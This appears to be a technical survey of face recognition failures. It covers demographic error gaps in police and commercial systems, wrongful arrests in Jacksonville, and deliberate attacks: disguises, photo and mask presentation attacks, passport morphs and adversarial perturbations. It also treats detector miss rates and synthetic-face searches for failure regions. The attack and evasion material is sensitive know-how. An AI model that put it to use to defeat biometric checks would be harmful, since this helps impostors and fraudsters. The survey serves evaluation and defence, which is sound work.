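**Training data.** A network trained on few faces from a region may not learn which features distinguish people there. The main evidence is that in 2019 NIST found that several algorithms developed in China reversed the usual pattern and had low false match rates on East Asian faces. If East Asian faces were more alike, these algorithms should have had high false match rates too. Their developers probably trained on more East Asian faces, but NIST could not inspect the training data, and these developers may have differed from others in other ways.

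Balancing the data does not always remove a gap. Vítor Albiero, Kai Zhang and Kevin Bowyer (2020) trained networks 42 times with different proportions of men and women, using three training rules and two datasets. Equal numbers did not produce equal accuracy. The gap was smallest when the training set contained more men than women, and the networks with the smallest gap were not the most accurate for either sex. Too few women in the training data therefore cannot be the whole reason for women's higher error rates. Differences in hairstyle and make-up may contribute, but they are hard to separate from anatomy in real photographs. (Synthetic faces let an experimenter change one attribute at a time.)

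**Similar embeddings within a group.** Networks tend to give people of the same sex, age and origin similar embeddings, so false matches mostly happen within groups. John Howard, Yevgeniy Sirotin and Arun Vemury (2019) measured this with one commercial algorithm, in another study that ISO/IEC reviewed. Its FMR was more than 400 times higher for two people of the same race, sex and age group than for two people who differed in all three. The rates within such groups varied less than threefold and were highest for older white men.

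That ranking contradicts the usual one, but it comes from a small group of volunteers and a single algorithm. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every algorithm fails the same people. The 400-fold effect is more important for test design, because it shows how much the choice of impostor pairs matters.

The closeness of embeddings explains how a false match happens but not why one group's embeddings lie closer together than another's, so it is compatible with the training-data explanation. Results from the Chinese algorithms suggest that training accounts for a good part of the difference between regions, while twins show that anatomy sets a limit. More varied training data is therefore a sensible remedy for false matches, but may not be a complete one. For false non-matches, operators should probably fix the lighting and the camera first.

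### British police software

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that British police use to search custody photographs on the Police National Database. The software came from the German company Cognitec. The main finding, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, was that error rates were significantly higher for women, older people and people with darker skin. NPL's December 2025 report includes these false positive rates at one of the lower thresholds NPL tested.

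| People searched for | FPIR |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

Results broken down only by race would have hidden the 25-fold difference between Black men and Black women. The combination of "Black" and "female" describes this failure region better than either label alone.

The police tried raising the threshold. According to the *Guardian*, the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, and police chiefs went back to the lower setting. Some of the lost matches must have been false, so not all of the drop was a loss to investigators. Newer software might have been a better option. Version 5.5 of Cognitec's software used an algorithm called B12, and the company had completely replaced the face-finding component in B14, two generations later. The results are therefore weak evidence about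 Cognitec's current products, but they do apply to the software that police were using.

NPL had reached a milder conclusion in 2023, when it tested NEC software that London's Metropolitan Police use to scan crowds. At a threshold of 0.6 it found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups, but at lower thresholds Black people had more false matches. The stricter setting clearly reduced the number of people harmed. The test is weaker evidence that the remaining errors fell equally on all groups, because NPL saw so few false matches at 0.6 that it could have detected only a very large difference.

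### Members of Congress and the 80% threshold

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition service to compare photographs of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 public arrest photographs. Rekognition falsely matched 28 members. Eleven of these, or 39%, were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

Amazon objected that the ACLU had kept the default threshold, which reported any match with a "confidence" of 80% or more. Amazon said it advised police to use at least 95%, and later 99%. Amazon repeated the test at 99% with a gallery of more than 850,000 faces and reported no false matches.

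The objection is fair, but the 80% threshold was less lenient than it sounds. False matches for 28 of 535 members, an FPIR of 5.2%, in a gallery of 25,000 imply an average FMR of about one in 465,000 if the comparisons were independent. That is stricter than the one in 100,000 at which NIST compares algorithms on mugshots. Much of the high FPIR came from the size of the gallery. At the same FMR, Amazon's larger gallery would have produced a false match for about 84% of the members.

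Amazon reported no false matches in 535 searches, but the true false match rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Amazon also did not say how many people the service would miss at a 99% threshold. Police do not always use the setting a vendor recommends. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early police customer, told Gizmodo in 2019 that it used no threshold at all.

The racial disparity is suggestive but hard to interpret. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if false matches fell on members of Congress at random, 11 or more of the 28 would be people of colour only about 1.5% of the time. But false matches occur mostly within groups, and Black people are overrepresented in American arrest photographs. Black members may therefore have had more potential look-alikes in the gallery than white members did, which could have raised their risk even if the algorithm's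 FMR was the same within every group. The ACLU would have needed the race of the people in the gallery to separate this effect from differences in FMR between groups, though the risk to a real person searched in such a gallery is the same whatever the cause.

### Wrongful arrests in Jacksonville

In 2023 someone tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A face recognition search matched the suspect to Robert Dillon, who lived in Fort Myers. Police arrested him eight months after the match (Waagmeester, *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*, 2026). Dillon told them he had been more than 300 miles away during the incident (CBS News, *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, 2026). In June 2026 he sued the Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. CBS News counts more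 than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years.

A second case became public in September. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes how an investigation by the same sheriff's office implicated a 38-year-old man, whom Payne calls Nick. He lost $45,000, and a court temporarily separated him from his daughter. A judge later ordered the case expunged. Payne blames faulty use of face recognition and a lack of rigour in the investigation.

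In these cases the software pointed to the wrong man, so in one sense the algorithm failed. But Grother treats the algorithm and its human reviewer as one system, because a search without a threshold always returns candidates, and all of them are wrong when the culprit is not in the gallery. If the culprit is in the gallery in half of all cases and the software ranks him first in 90% of those, the top candidate is the culprit in only 45% of searches, even though the algorithm is performing well.

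Human reviewers miss many of these errors. In an experiment that Grother cites, David White and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of candidates an algorithm had picked from a large passport database. The participants were wrong on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and passport officers who did this work daily were no better than students. Specially trained examiners did about 20 percentage points better. The task is hard because the algorithm has already discarded everyone who looks obviously different.

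The same selection weakens the line-ups that follow in many investigations. The software chose the top candidate for his resemblance to the culprit, so a witness may well pick him if police put his photograph in a line-up. This is much weaker confirmation than it would be for a suspect found in some other way. Useful confirmation has to come from evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as phone records, bank records or a check of where the suspect was that day.

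In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) faults the police for treating candidates as probable cause for an arrest instead of as leads to investigate. A better algorithm would have returned fewer innocent people in searches, but still some. To find out whether Dillon's case is also a singular failure, a tester would have to search with other photographs of the culprit, and with other algorithms, and see whether Dillon's face kept coming up.

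## Failures caused on purpose

Some people want a face recognition system to fail. A gambler banned from a casino may try to enter unrecognised, which is called evasion or obfuscation. A thief may try to get into someone else's bank account with her own face, which is called impersonation. Evasion succeeds through a false non-match or a missed search, and impersonation through a false match. Attackers choose the conditions that the system has to handle, so a weakness that affects 0.2% of ordinary travellers can help every attacker who knows about it.

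Attackers can alter what the camera sees or alter the image file, and the main methods exploit different steps.

| Method | Usual aim | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise | Evasion or impersonation | Detection, alignment or embedding |
| Photo, screen or mask showing another face | Impersonation | Capture, which lacks a check for a live face |
| Morph, a blend of two people's photographs | Sharing one identity document | Enrolment, which accepts the blend as a portrait |
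| Small computed changes to an image | Evasion or impersonation | Embedding |

### Disguises and impersonators

The best-known tests of disguise are two competitions called Disguised Faces in the Wild. *Recognizing Disguised Faces in the Wild* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2018) presents the dataset for the first, which has 11,157 images of 1,000 people, mostly celebrities. Each person has an undisguised portrait and up to 12 pictures in hats, veils, sunglasses, false beards or heavy make-up. Most also have a second undisguised portrait and photographs of impersonators, who resemble them deliberately or by accident.

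Twelve teams entered. The table gives the lowest error rate in each test.

| Test | Genuine pairs | Impostor pairs | FNMR at an FMR of 1% | FNMR at an FMR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Two undisguised portraits | A person and an impersonator | 3.2% | 42.4% |
| Obfuscation | At least one disguised picture | Two different people, no impersonators | 9.4% | 19.4% |
| Overall | Both kinds | Both kinds | 9.4% | 20.7% |

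The best system rejected people who wore no disguise 42.4% of the time. Impersonators scored so high that the threshold needed to keep them out also excluded ordinary portraits.

The overall test barely reflects this problem because, judging by the published counts, impersonators supply only about 24,000 of its nine million impostor pairs. An FMR of 0.1% allows about 9,000 false matches, so a system could accept a third of the impersonator pairs and still stay within the limit.

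At the stricter setting, at least two of the three best systems failed on 24% of the genuine pairs. Most of these pairs had something covering the eyes, while changes of hairstyle caused few failures. Covering the eyes hides two of the usual landmarks and detail that the embedding network needs, so alignment and embedding may both have failed.

*Disguised Faces in the Wild 2019* (Singh, Chawla and colleagues, 2019) describes the second competition, which added plastic surgery and bridal make-up. According to the 2020 review by Singh and colleagues, the entries accepted fewer than 10% of genuine pairs when the test allowed no false matches, and impersonators were the hardest subset in both years. The 10% figure is fragile because, at that setting, one exceptional likeness or one wrong label could account for most of the failure.

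Later systems handle disguise far better. *Heterogeneous Face Recognition On Disguised 2*, an undated table of results on the 2019 images, includes results for a method called A2-LINK at a false match rate of one in 10,000. It rejected 2.8% of genuine pairs in the obfuscation test and 4.0% in the plastic surgery test, but 45.6% in the impersonation test.

Some of the progress on disguise may have made algorithms worse at distinguishing impersonators from the people they imitate. *Heterogeneous Face Recognition On Disguised 1* shows that, on the 2018 images, A2-LINK cut its predecessor's FNMR from 27.9% to 6.9% in the obfuscation test but raised it from 24.6% to 30.7% in the impersonation test. A network that learns to ignore changes in appearance might also ignore some differences between look-alikes. But the trade-off is not inevitable, because A2-LINK did slightly better than its predecessor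 against impersonators on the 2019 images.

### Photographs, screens and masks

Holding a photograph of the account owner up to a camera is a presentation attack. The recognition software works as intended, because the face in the photograph is the owner's. A more accurate network would, if anything, match it more reliably. The system lacks a way to detect that the face does not belong to the person standing there.

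Vendors therefore add a separate face analysis algorithm to detect such attacks. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 of these detectors from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 ordinary presentations. All 82 targeted impersonation, and 27 also targeted evasion. The table shows the lowest share of attacks that any detector missed when it raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary photographs.

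| Attack | Missed as impersonation | Missed as evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, with its frame and the person's hands visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same pictures, cropped to exclude frame and hands | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |

NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect well, so the zeros are weak evidence about the attacks it kept secret. The zeros also come from limited samples, such as just 207 silicone-mask images. Cropping the images raised every detector's error rates, which suggests that the detectors had been using the edge of a tablet or a pair of hands as a clue.

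Summing the scores of four good detectors outperformed the best single detector on every impersonation attack, evidently because the detectors make partly different mistakes.

The evaluation covered only software that examines a finished picture or video. It left out depth sensors, infrared cameras, requests to blink or turn the head, and attacks that feed an image directly into the software. In a separate US government test, a product from the company ID R&D detected every attack, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reported in September that the Department of Homeland Security was extending its tests to cover attackers' newer tools.

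### Morphs

If a passport office accepts a morph of two people's faces as a portrait, both people may be able to travel on the passport. The failure begins at enrolment and affects every later comparison with that portrait.

The morph matches both people because its embedding is similar enough to each of theirs. The embeddings of two unrelated people are often nearly at right angles to each other. If the morph's embedding lay exactly halfway between them, its similarity to each would be about cos 45°, or 0.71. Suppose a new photograph of one of the two would score 0.80 against his real portrait. If the differences between those two pictures are unrelated to the other person, the new photograph would score about 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.57 against the morph, well above a threshold of 0.40.

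A morph is the closest real counterpart to the crosses between classes in Singh's figure. It also violates the assumption that each photograph shows one person, which Liu's ideal for embeddings depends on.

More accurate networks do not necessarily resist morphs better. Raising the score against the true portrait from 0.80 to 0.90 also raises the score against the morph, to 0.64, while the operator still sets the threshold from strangers' scores. NIST's results fit this account. Its *FATE MORPH* evaluation measures the share of morphs that match both people at an FMR of one in 10,000. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reported that leading developers had greatly reduced their ordinary miss rates over seven years but had become little or no better at resisting morphs. NIST hopes that learning to tell twins apart would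 also make algorithms resist morphs, which is plausible because both tasks require finer distinctions than telling strangers apart.

Until then, defence depends on detectors. A single-image detector examines only the submitted photograph for traces such as odd skin texture or ghostly edges around the iris and nostrils. A differential detector also uses a trusted photograph, such as one taken at the border. In August 2025, NIST reported the figures below for the best detectors. The single-image figures are for a false alarm rate of 1%.

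| Detector | Morphs from familiar software | Morphs from unfamiliar software |
|---|---|---|
| Single-image | Up to 100% detected | Can fall well below 40% |
| Differential | 72–90% detected | 72–90% detected |

The difference arises because a single-image detector learns whatever separates the morphs in its training set from the real photographs. That may be the traces left by a few morphing programs, and a new program leaves different traces. Ngan and Grother (2025) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that differential detectors usually build on face recognition and compare identities, so they depend less on the morphing method.

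Even familiar morphs become hard to detect once they are printed and scanned, as happens at some passport offices that still accept paper photographs. In *Printed and Scanned*, Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) printed and scanned 204 real portraits and 5,483 morphs, then ran eight single-image detectors that had trained only on digital files. The average equal error rate, measured at the threshold where a detector misses morphs as often as it flags real photographs, rose from 11.00% to 41.85%. Guessing would give 50%. One detector went from 5.10% to 77.51%, which means it generally rated real portraits as more suspicious than morphs.

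Printing turns colours into patterns of ink dots and scanning adds noise, which can hide the fine traces that the detectors rely on. The facial likeness remains, and the printed morphs still fooled four recognition systems. Training on scanned pictures would probably restore some of the lost detection performance, but Paulo and colleagues ruled it out to measure how existing detectors perform on a change absent from their training data.

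Newer designs try to make detectors less dependent on such traces. *XSA-MAD* (Jin, Tokumasu and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector to connect images with written descriptions of identity, facial geometry, texture and consistency. The detector's equal error rate was 2.92% on morphs from one family of image generators. One of its two test sets was the digital collection that Paulo's team later printed, so it is unknown whether the detector would do as well on printed and scanned images.

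Morph detectors are even harder to use in practice because morphs are rare. Suppose 100 of a million travellers carry morphs, and a differential detector catches 72% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags 72 morphs and about 10,000 honest travellers, so only one alarm in 140 is correct. Nobody knows how many morphs are in circulation. NIST's Mei Ngan suggests running detectors in the background at first and investigating flagged cases later.

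A passport office can also detect morphs by searching its gallery with the submitted picture, because a morph may match two different people with high scores. NIST found that when the gallery held one photograph per person, the best method detected 92% of morphs if both people were enrolled and 77% if only the applicant was, again with 1% false alarms. Taking the photograph at the office would prevent most morphs from being submitted.

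### Computed perturbations

An adversarial example is an image with a small, calculated change that causes a network to make a mistake. The embedding can be wrong even when the detector and the landmark model work normally. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels contains 37,632 numbers. Changing each one very slightly in a chosen direction can add up to a large change in the embedding, even if a person sees no difference. The networks that did badly on TALFW failed this way.

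Attackers can use methods other than noise. The review by Singh and colleagues cites an attack that shifted facial landmarks and succeeded more than 98% of the time against leading networks. An attacker can also use a face generator to change apparent age or add glasses.

*FaceSec* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested attacks on five face recognition systems, varying the kind of change, the attacker's knowledge and aim, and whether one change had to work on many pictures. Knowing the network's design helped attackers much more than knowing its training data. Face-mask attacks were usually the most effective, even against networks trained to resist attacks. Changing pixels directly requires access to the image file, which a traveller at a supervised gate should not have.

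### Do adversarial and natural failures share a cause?

Singh's review urged researchers to find out why adversarial examples exist, and pointed to work by Justin Gilmer and others. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that adversarial examples follow from the ordinary mistakes networks make on noisy pictures.

Their argument starts with a correctly classified picture at distance d from a flat decision boundary. Random noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value pushes the picture in all directions, but only the push towards the boundary can cause an error. That push also has a standard deviation of σ, however many pixels there are. If μ is the error rate in noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution,

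μ = Φ(−d/σ), so d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

If the decision boundary is flat and a network fails on 1% of pictures with noise of σ = 0.1, on pixel values from 0 to 1, the nearest error is only 0.23 from the original picture. A typical noisy picture is σ√n from the original, where n is the number of pixel values. For a face crop with 37,632 values, this distance is 19.4, or 83 times as far as the nearest error.

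Real boundaries are not flat, but for most pictures in two collections of everyday objects, errors appeared at roughly the predicted distance. One exception was a photograph of a panda, for which the formula predicted an error at 0.246 but a search for any wrong answer found one at 0.024.

A theorem shows that, among boundaries of any shape with the same error rate μ below one half, a flat one gives noisy pictures the greatest median distance from an error. At least half of all noisy versions of a picture therefore lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so a network that makes mistakes in this kind of noise cannot also be immune to small changes to noisy pictures.

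For a passport gate, the error set would be all photographs of the traveller that score below the threshold against her portrait. The networks in Kang's tests made many errors on noisy images, so their vulnerability to small perturbations should not be surprising. But applying the formula requires the error rate on a single photograph over many random draws of noise, not an average over a test set.

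The same formula shows why an adversarial example is poor evidence about ordinary use. If a photograph's nearest error is at a distance of 0.23, an attacker with access to the file can always cause a failure.

| Camera noise (σ) | Chance of a failure without an attacker |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | Less than 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 0.05 | About 1 in 600,000 |
| 0.10 | 1% |
| 0.20 | 12% |

The perturbation shows how little an image must change to cause the failure. To say how often travellers will encounter the failure, a tester must also know the camera's noise, because the failure might happen daily in a very dark corridor but would never happen by accident at a well-lit gate.

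Noise is also only one natural condition, and not all failures seem to have the same cause. Ford and colleagues found that training a network on adversarial examples helped with noise and blur but reduced accuracy in fog and under the strongest loss of contrast, where it fell from 85.7% to 55.3%.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, give another reason to distinguish adversarial errors from ordinary ones. They used an artificial image task with a known true boundary between classes and practically unlimited training data. Ordinary errors lay close to that boundary and were hard for people too, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When they allowed only changes that produced images that could occur in the task, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and most of the rest were ordinary hard cases. Training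 with noise had a similar effect, as one would expect from Ford's argument.

Failures caused by small deliberate perturbations and failures in random noise therefore probably share a cause. None of these experiments used faces, and they do not show that failures on profile views, ageing or twins have the same cause. Several defences that later proved ineffective had also failed to reduce errors in noise, so a noise test is still an easy check on a vendor who advertises resistance to attacks, although passing it would not show that the system works in fog.

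## Searching for failure regions with synthetic faces

Attackers search for images that a network gets wrong. Testers can run the same kind of search over faces that might appear at a gate, such as someone with an unusual jaw or new glasses. Searching with real photographs is slow because each new pose or face shape needs another session or volunteer. Synthetic faces let the tester set each condition directly and have a program choose what to try next, but a failure on one may come from a flaw in the software that generated it.

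### A face simulator and a search that learns

In 2022, Ruiz and colleagues used FLAME, a 3D head model based on 3,800 scans of real heads, to search for face recognition failures. Separate sets of numbers control head shape, skin texture, expression, pose and lighting, and rendering software turns them into a picture. Shape and texture define the person, so rendering the same shape and texture from the front and the side gives a genuine pair.

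Let ρ be the list of numbers and C the range that the tester allows. The objective is to

find the ρ in C that maximises E[ L(f(x), y) ]

where x is a rendered pair, y is the correct answer, f is the network and L is a loss that grows as the network does worse. This is the worst-case risk defined earlier, with simulator settings in place of conditions. Ruiz and colleagues settle for less than the maximum, and stop at any ρ whose loss is high enough for the network to give the wrong answer.

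Trying every combination of 30 or more numbers is impossible, and the researchers could not calculate directly which change in ρ would lower the similarity score. They therefore used a policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning. The "policy" is a normal distribution from which the program draws faces to try. Its variance σ² is fixed at 0.05 for each number, and the program learns its mean μ. Each iteration has four steps:

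1. Draw K settings ρ_1 to ρ_K from the policy.
2. Render a genuine pair for each setting and score it with the network.
3. Stop if the network rejects any of the pairs.
4. Otherwise, give each setting a reward R_k, which is higher the worse the network did, and move the policy towards the settings with high rewards.

The last step relies on a general rule for the gradient of the expected reward J:

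∇J = E[ ∇log π(ρ) · R(ρ) ]

where π(ρ) is the probability density of drawing ρ. For a normal distribution, ∇log π(ρ) with respect to the mean is (ρ − μ)/σ², so the update becomes

μ ← μ + α · (1/K) · Σ_k [ (ρ_k − μ)/σ² ] · (R_k − β)

where α is a step size and β is a baseline, such as the average reward. (The paper defines the reward as the negative of the loss. This is evidently a sign error, since it would steer the search towards pairs that the network gets right.)

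Suppose a single number controls the length of the nose, μ is 0 and the program tries +0.2 and −0.2. The longer nose gives a similarity score of 0.45 and the shorter one 0.55. If the reward is minus the score, the rewards are −0.45 and −0.55, which are 0.05 above and 0.05 below the baseline of −0.50. The formula then moves μ by 0.2α towards longer noses, and the next faces cluster around the new μ.

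### Networks deprived of some poses

A simulator is useful only if it reveals weaknesses that a network also has on real faces. To check this, Ruiz and colleagues deliberately created weaknesses in two networks. They trained one network on all of CASIA-WebFace, a public training set of about 491,000 photographs, a second on the same set without heads turned far to one side (side A), and a third on the set without heads turned far to the other (side B). They then used each network to compare frontal and turned views of 25 simulated people. The table shows how far the average similarity scores of the second and third networks fell below that of the first.

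| Simulated view | Trained without side A | Trained without side B |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile, side A | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Frontal | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Full profile, side B | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Each network did worst on the poses missing from its training, so the simulator revealed the weakness. The effect was not limited to those poses, because removing side A also lowered the network's score on side B by 0.10. The researchers compared the networks only on simulated faces and inferred the weakness on real faces from which photographs were missing in training, which is reasonable for something as basic as head angle. The experiment validates the simulator for pose but does not test the search, because the researchers simply turned the heads through a range of angles.

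### What the 36% means

For the main experiment, the team used a network that scored 99.1% on LFW. The program could vary 15 shape and 15 texture numbers, each within two standard deviations of the average. The network compared a frontal view of each face with a profile view, and it matched 99 of 100 faces drawn at random. The team then ran the search 100 times, with at most 200 iterations each, and reported an accuracy of 36%.

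This figure is the share of searches that ended without finding a failure. The other 64 each found a face that the network could not match with itself. No population of travellers would have an error rate of 64%, because the searches were designed to find failures. The figure also depends on how many iterations the tester allows. For the same network, allowing 2,000 would probably lower it, and allowing only one would bring it close to the result for random faces.

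The similar scores on LFW (99.1%) and random synthetic faces (99%) are also less reassuring than they look. LFW includes pairs of different people and few profile views, while every synthetic pair showed the same person and included a profile view. With only 100 random faces, the true rate on synthetic faces could plausibly be anywhere from about 95% to nearly 100%.

A second experiment covered four networks and let the program vary 62 numbers: 30 for shape, 30 for texture and two for the angle of the head. "Random optimisation" in the table is a simpler search that takes random steps.

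| Network | Uniform random faces matched | Wider random faces matched | Random optimisation found no failure | Learned search found no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, ResNet50 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 93% | 49% |
| CosFace, ResNet50 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 86% | 57% |
| ArcFace, SE-ResNet50 | 99.8% | 97.7% | 73% | 34% |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 100% | 99.8% | 96% | 58% |

All four networks scored about 99% on LFW, so the search revealed differences that LFW did not. The evidence for the search's efficiency is mixed. For the first network, Ruiz and colleagues count 51 failures in 12,587 iterations of the learned search, or about four per 1,000, compared with one per 1,000 for uniform random faces. The wider random sampling produced more failures than the learned search, at seven per 1,000. But its faces were probably more extreme, because its spread was so large that nearly a third of the values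 for each number would fall outside the allowed range unless the software cut them off. The comparison also counts iterations rather than faces, and each iteration of the learned search tests K faces.

Extreme faces may be implausible. A value two standard deviations from the average is not unusual for one feature, but a face can be near that limit on every feature at once. If 30 shape numbers vary independently and normally between people, as such models assume, fewer than one person in ten billion is as far from the average as a face with all 30 at their limits. In their supplement, Ruiz and colleagues report that unsuccessful searches mostly got stuck at the edges of the allowed range. They don't report how many successful ones ended near the edges.

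Many of the faces that failed had long noses, tucked-in jaws, very pale or very dark skin, or asymmetric features. The supplement's explanation for the jaws is that the third and fourth shape parameters change the back of the head and the depth of the jaw, which show in profile but hardly at all from the front, so the two views look like different people. Ruiz and colleagues did not ask people to match these pairs, so some pairs may not contain enough information for anyone to match them.

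### From one failure to a region

One failing face could be a freak. To find out whether its neighbours fail too, Ruiz and colleagues used a flood fill, the method by which a paint program colours an enclosed area. The program lays a grid over the space of settings and starts at the known failure. Each point has 2n neighbours, one step up and one step down in each of n numbers. The program tests a neighbour and, if the network fails there too, adds it to the region and puts that point's own untested neighbours on the list. In symbols, for a region A and a failure threshold T:

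if L(f(x_i), y_i) > T, then A ← A ∪ {ρ_i}, and add the unvisited neighbours of ρ_i to the list

The process ends when the list is empty, and the region's edges are where the network starts to work again. If the grid's steps are too large, the program can jump across a gap that separates two regions or miss a narrow region.

Ruiz and colleagues mapped failure regions in only two dimensions, the first shape number and the first texture number, using a neutral frontal face and an open-mouthed profile. A grid with ten values per number has 100 points for two numbers but 10^62 for all 62. Only one of the four networks, the ArcFace ResNet50, had a failure region in this plane. The MobileNet network looked the safest, with scores far above the threshold throughout the plane, yet 42 of 100 searches over all 62 numbers found a failure. A two-dimensional map that shows no failures is therefore poor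 evidence that a network has no failure regions.

If scores change smoothly with the settings, any face that scores clearly below the threshold has neighbours that do too, so finding a region around a failure is unsurprising. It would be more useful to know how large these regions are in all 62 dimensions and what share of plausible faces they contain.

### Small edits within an ellipsoid

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, limited changes to a face in a way that rules out the extreme combinations above. Their faces came from StyleGAN, a generator that turns a list of 512 numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic portrait. Earlier researchers had found directions in the space of codes that mostly change one attribute. Pérez and colleagues used five of these, for pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. If w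 is the code of a face, V holds the five directions and δ says how far to move along each, the edited face has the code

w* = w + Vᵀδ

The limit on δ is

√(δᵀMδ) ≤ 1, which is the same as Σ_i (δ_i/ε_i)² ≤ 1

where M is a matrix with 1/ε_i² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ε_i is the furthest that attribute i may move on its own. The allowed edits form an ellipsoid around the original face. The limits were 0.5 for pose, age and eyeglasses, 0.2 for gender and 0.8 for smile. An edit that uses 60% of the limit for pose can use at most 80% of the limit for age, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and then has nothing left for the other three.

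The team searched this ellipsoid with projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves δ in the direction that most increases the network's loss, and if δ leaves the ellipsoid, the program moves it back to the nearest point on the surface. They generated a gallery of 100,000 people with one portrait each and attacked 5,000 of them. A search succeeded if the network matched the edited face more closely to someone else's portrait than to the person's own. The test had no threshold, so it resembles a police search more than a passport gate.

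The "robust accuracy" is the share of people for whom the search found no failure.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, eyeglasses only | Robust accuracy, age only | Robust accuracy, pose only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 84.9% | 95.6% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 76.9% | 88.7% | 95.9% | 99.1% |
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 71.0% | 86.2% | 93.8% | 98.4% |

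The figures for single attributes come from the paper's 2022 preprint, *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*. Eyeglasses reduced the performance of all three networks the most, and accounted for the largest share of the allowed change when the search could combine attributes. Smile and gender reduced performance the least.

This ranking depends partly on the limits. A movement of 0.5 can put glasses on a face or take them off, while 0.2 barely alters apparent gender. Pérez and colleagues set the limits by looking at many generated faces and judging when the identity seemed to change, so different judges could have produced a different ranking. The vulnerability to glasses is still plausible, and the researchers note that people also find it harder to recognise someone who has just started or stopped wearing them.

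Combinations of attributes matter here too. With ArcFace, the five single-attribute searches found failures for at most 6.2% of people, which is the total if no one is counted twice. The combined search found failures for 15.1%, although it could not push every attribute to its full limit at once. So for at least 8.9% of people, the search found a failure only by combining small changes to several attributes.

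Robust accuracy fell from around 85% with 5,000 people in the gallery to around 70% with a million. Attacking 20,000 people instead of 1,000 made practically no difference, so the sample of 5,000 was large enough. Changing the size of the ellipsoid had a far larger effect, with ArcFace's robust accuracy at 98.3% for an ellipsoid a quarter of the original size and 4.1% for one eight times larger. At the larger size, many of the edited faces may no longer show the same person.

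### Why two searches disagreed

Pérez and colleagues used a second method, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), which looks for the smallest edit that causes a failure. It found one for each of the 5,000 people, but hardly any of these edits were inside the ellipsoid.

| Network | Failures within the limit, PGD | Failures within the limit, FAB |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 753 | 3 |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 1,154 | 10 |
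| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 1,449 | 13 |

The networks and faces were the same, so the difference must come from the searches. PGD succeeded if the edited portrait matched any of the other 99,999 people. FAB needs a separate calculation for each wrong identity, so the team limited it to ten per face. If the portrait could easily pass for someone outside those ten, FAB was unlikely to find that match.

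The preprint's tests of the settings support this explanation. On ArcFace, with one starting point and one target, FAB needed an average edit of 22.1 times the limit. With 20 of each, the average was 2.6 times the limit and still falling. More iterations hardly helped, so the researchers conclude that their version of FAB takes poor steps. FAB treats the decision boundary as flat near the current point, which is probably a bad approximation when each step passes through a face generator.

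FAB's results are therefore upper bounds on the smallest edit, and the true minimum is much lower for at least the 753 people for whom PGD succeeded. PGD's results have the same limitation, since ArcFace's robust accuracy fell from 99.2% with one iteration from one starting point to 83.0% with 20 iterations from 20 starting points. A tester whose search finds nothing should report how extensive the search was and try a second method.

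### Guarantees against changes in appearance

A search can't prove that no failure exists. Pérez and colleagues therefore tried certification, which gives a mathematical guarantee for a range of edits. They used randomised smoothing. Instead of classifying one face, the smoothed system makes many random edits of it and averages the network's answers:

g(w, p) = E[ F(w + Vᵀ(p + e)) ], where e is drawn from N(0, Σ)

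F is the generator followed by the network, p is a starting edit and e is random noise with covariance Σ. Let p_A be the smoothed probability of the top identity and p_B that of the runner-up. The top identity then stays the same for every further edit δ that satisfies

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ ½ · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reason is that a small shift in the centre of the noise can change these averages only by a limited amount. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, p_A is 0.90 and p_B is 0.05, the guarantee covers every edit shorter than 0.5 × 1.46 = 0.73.

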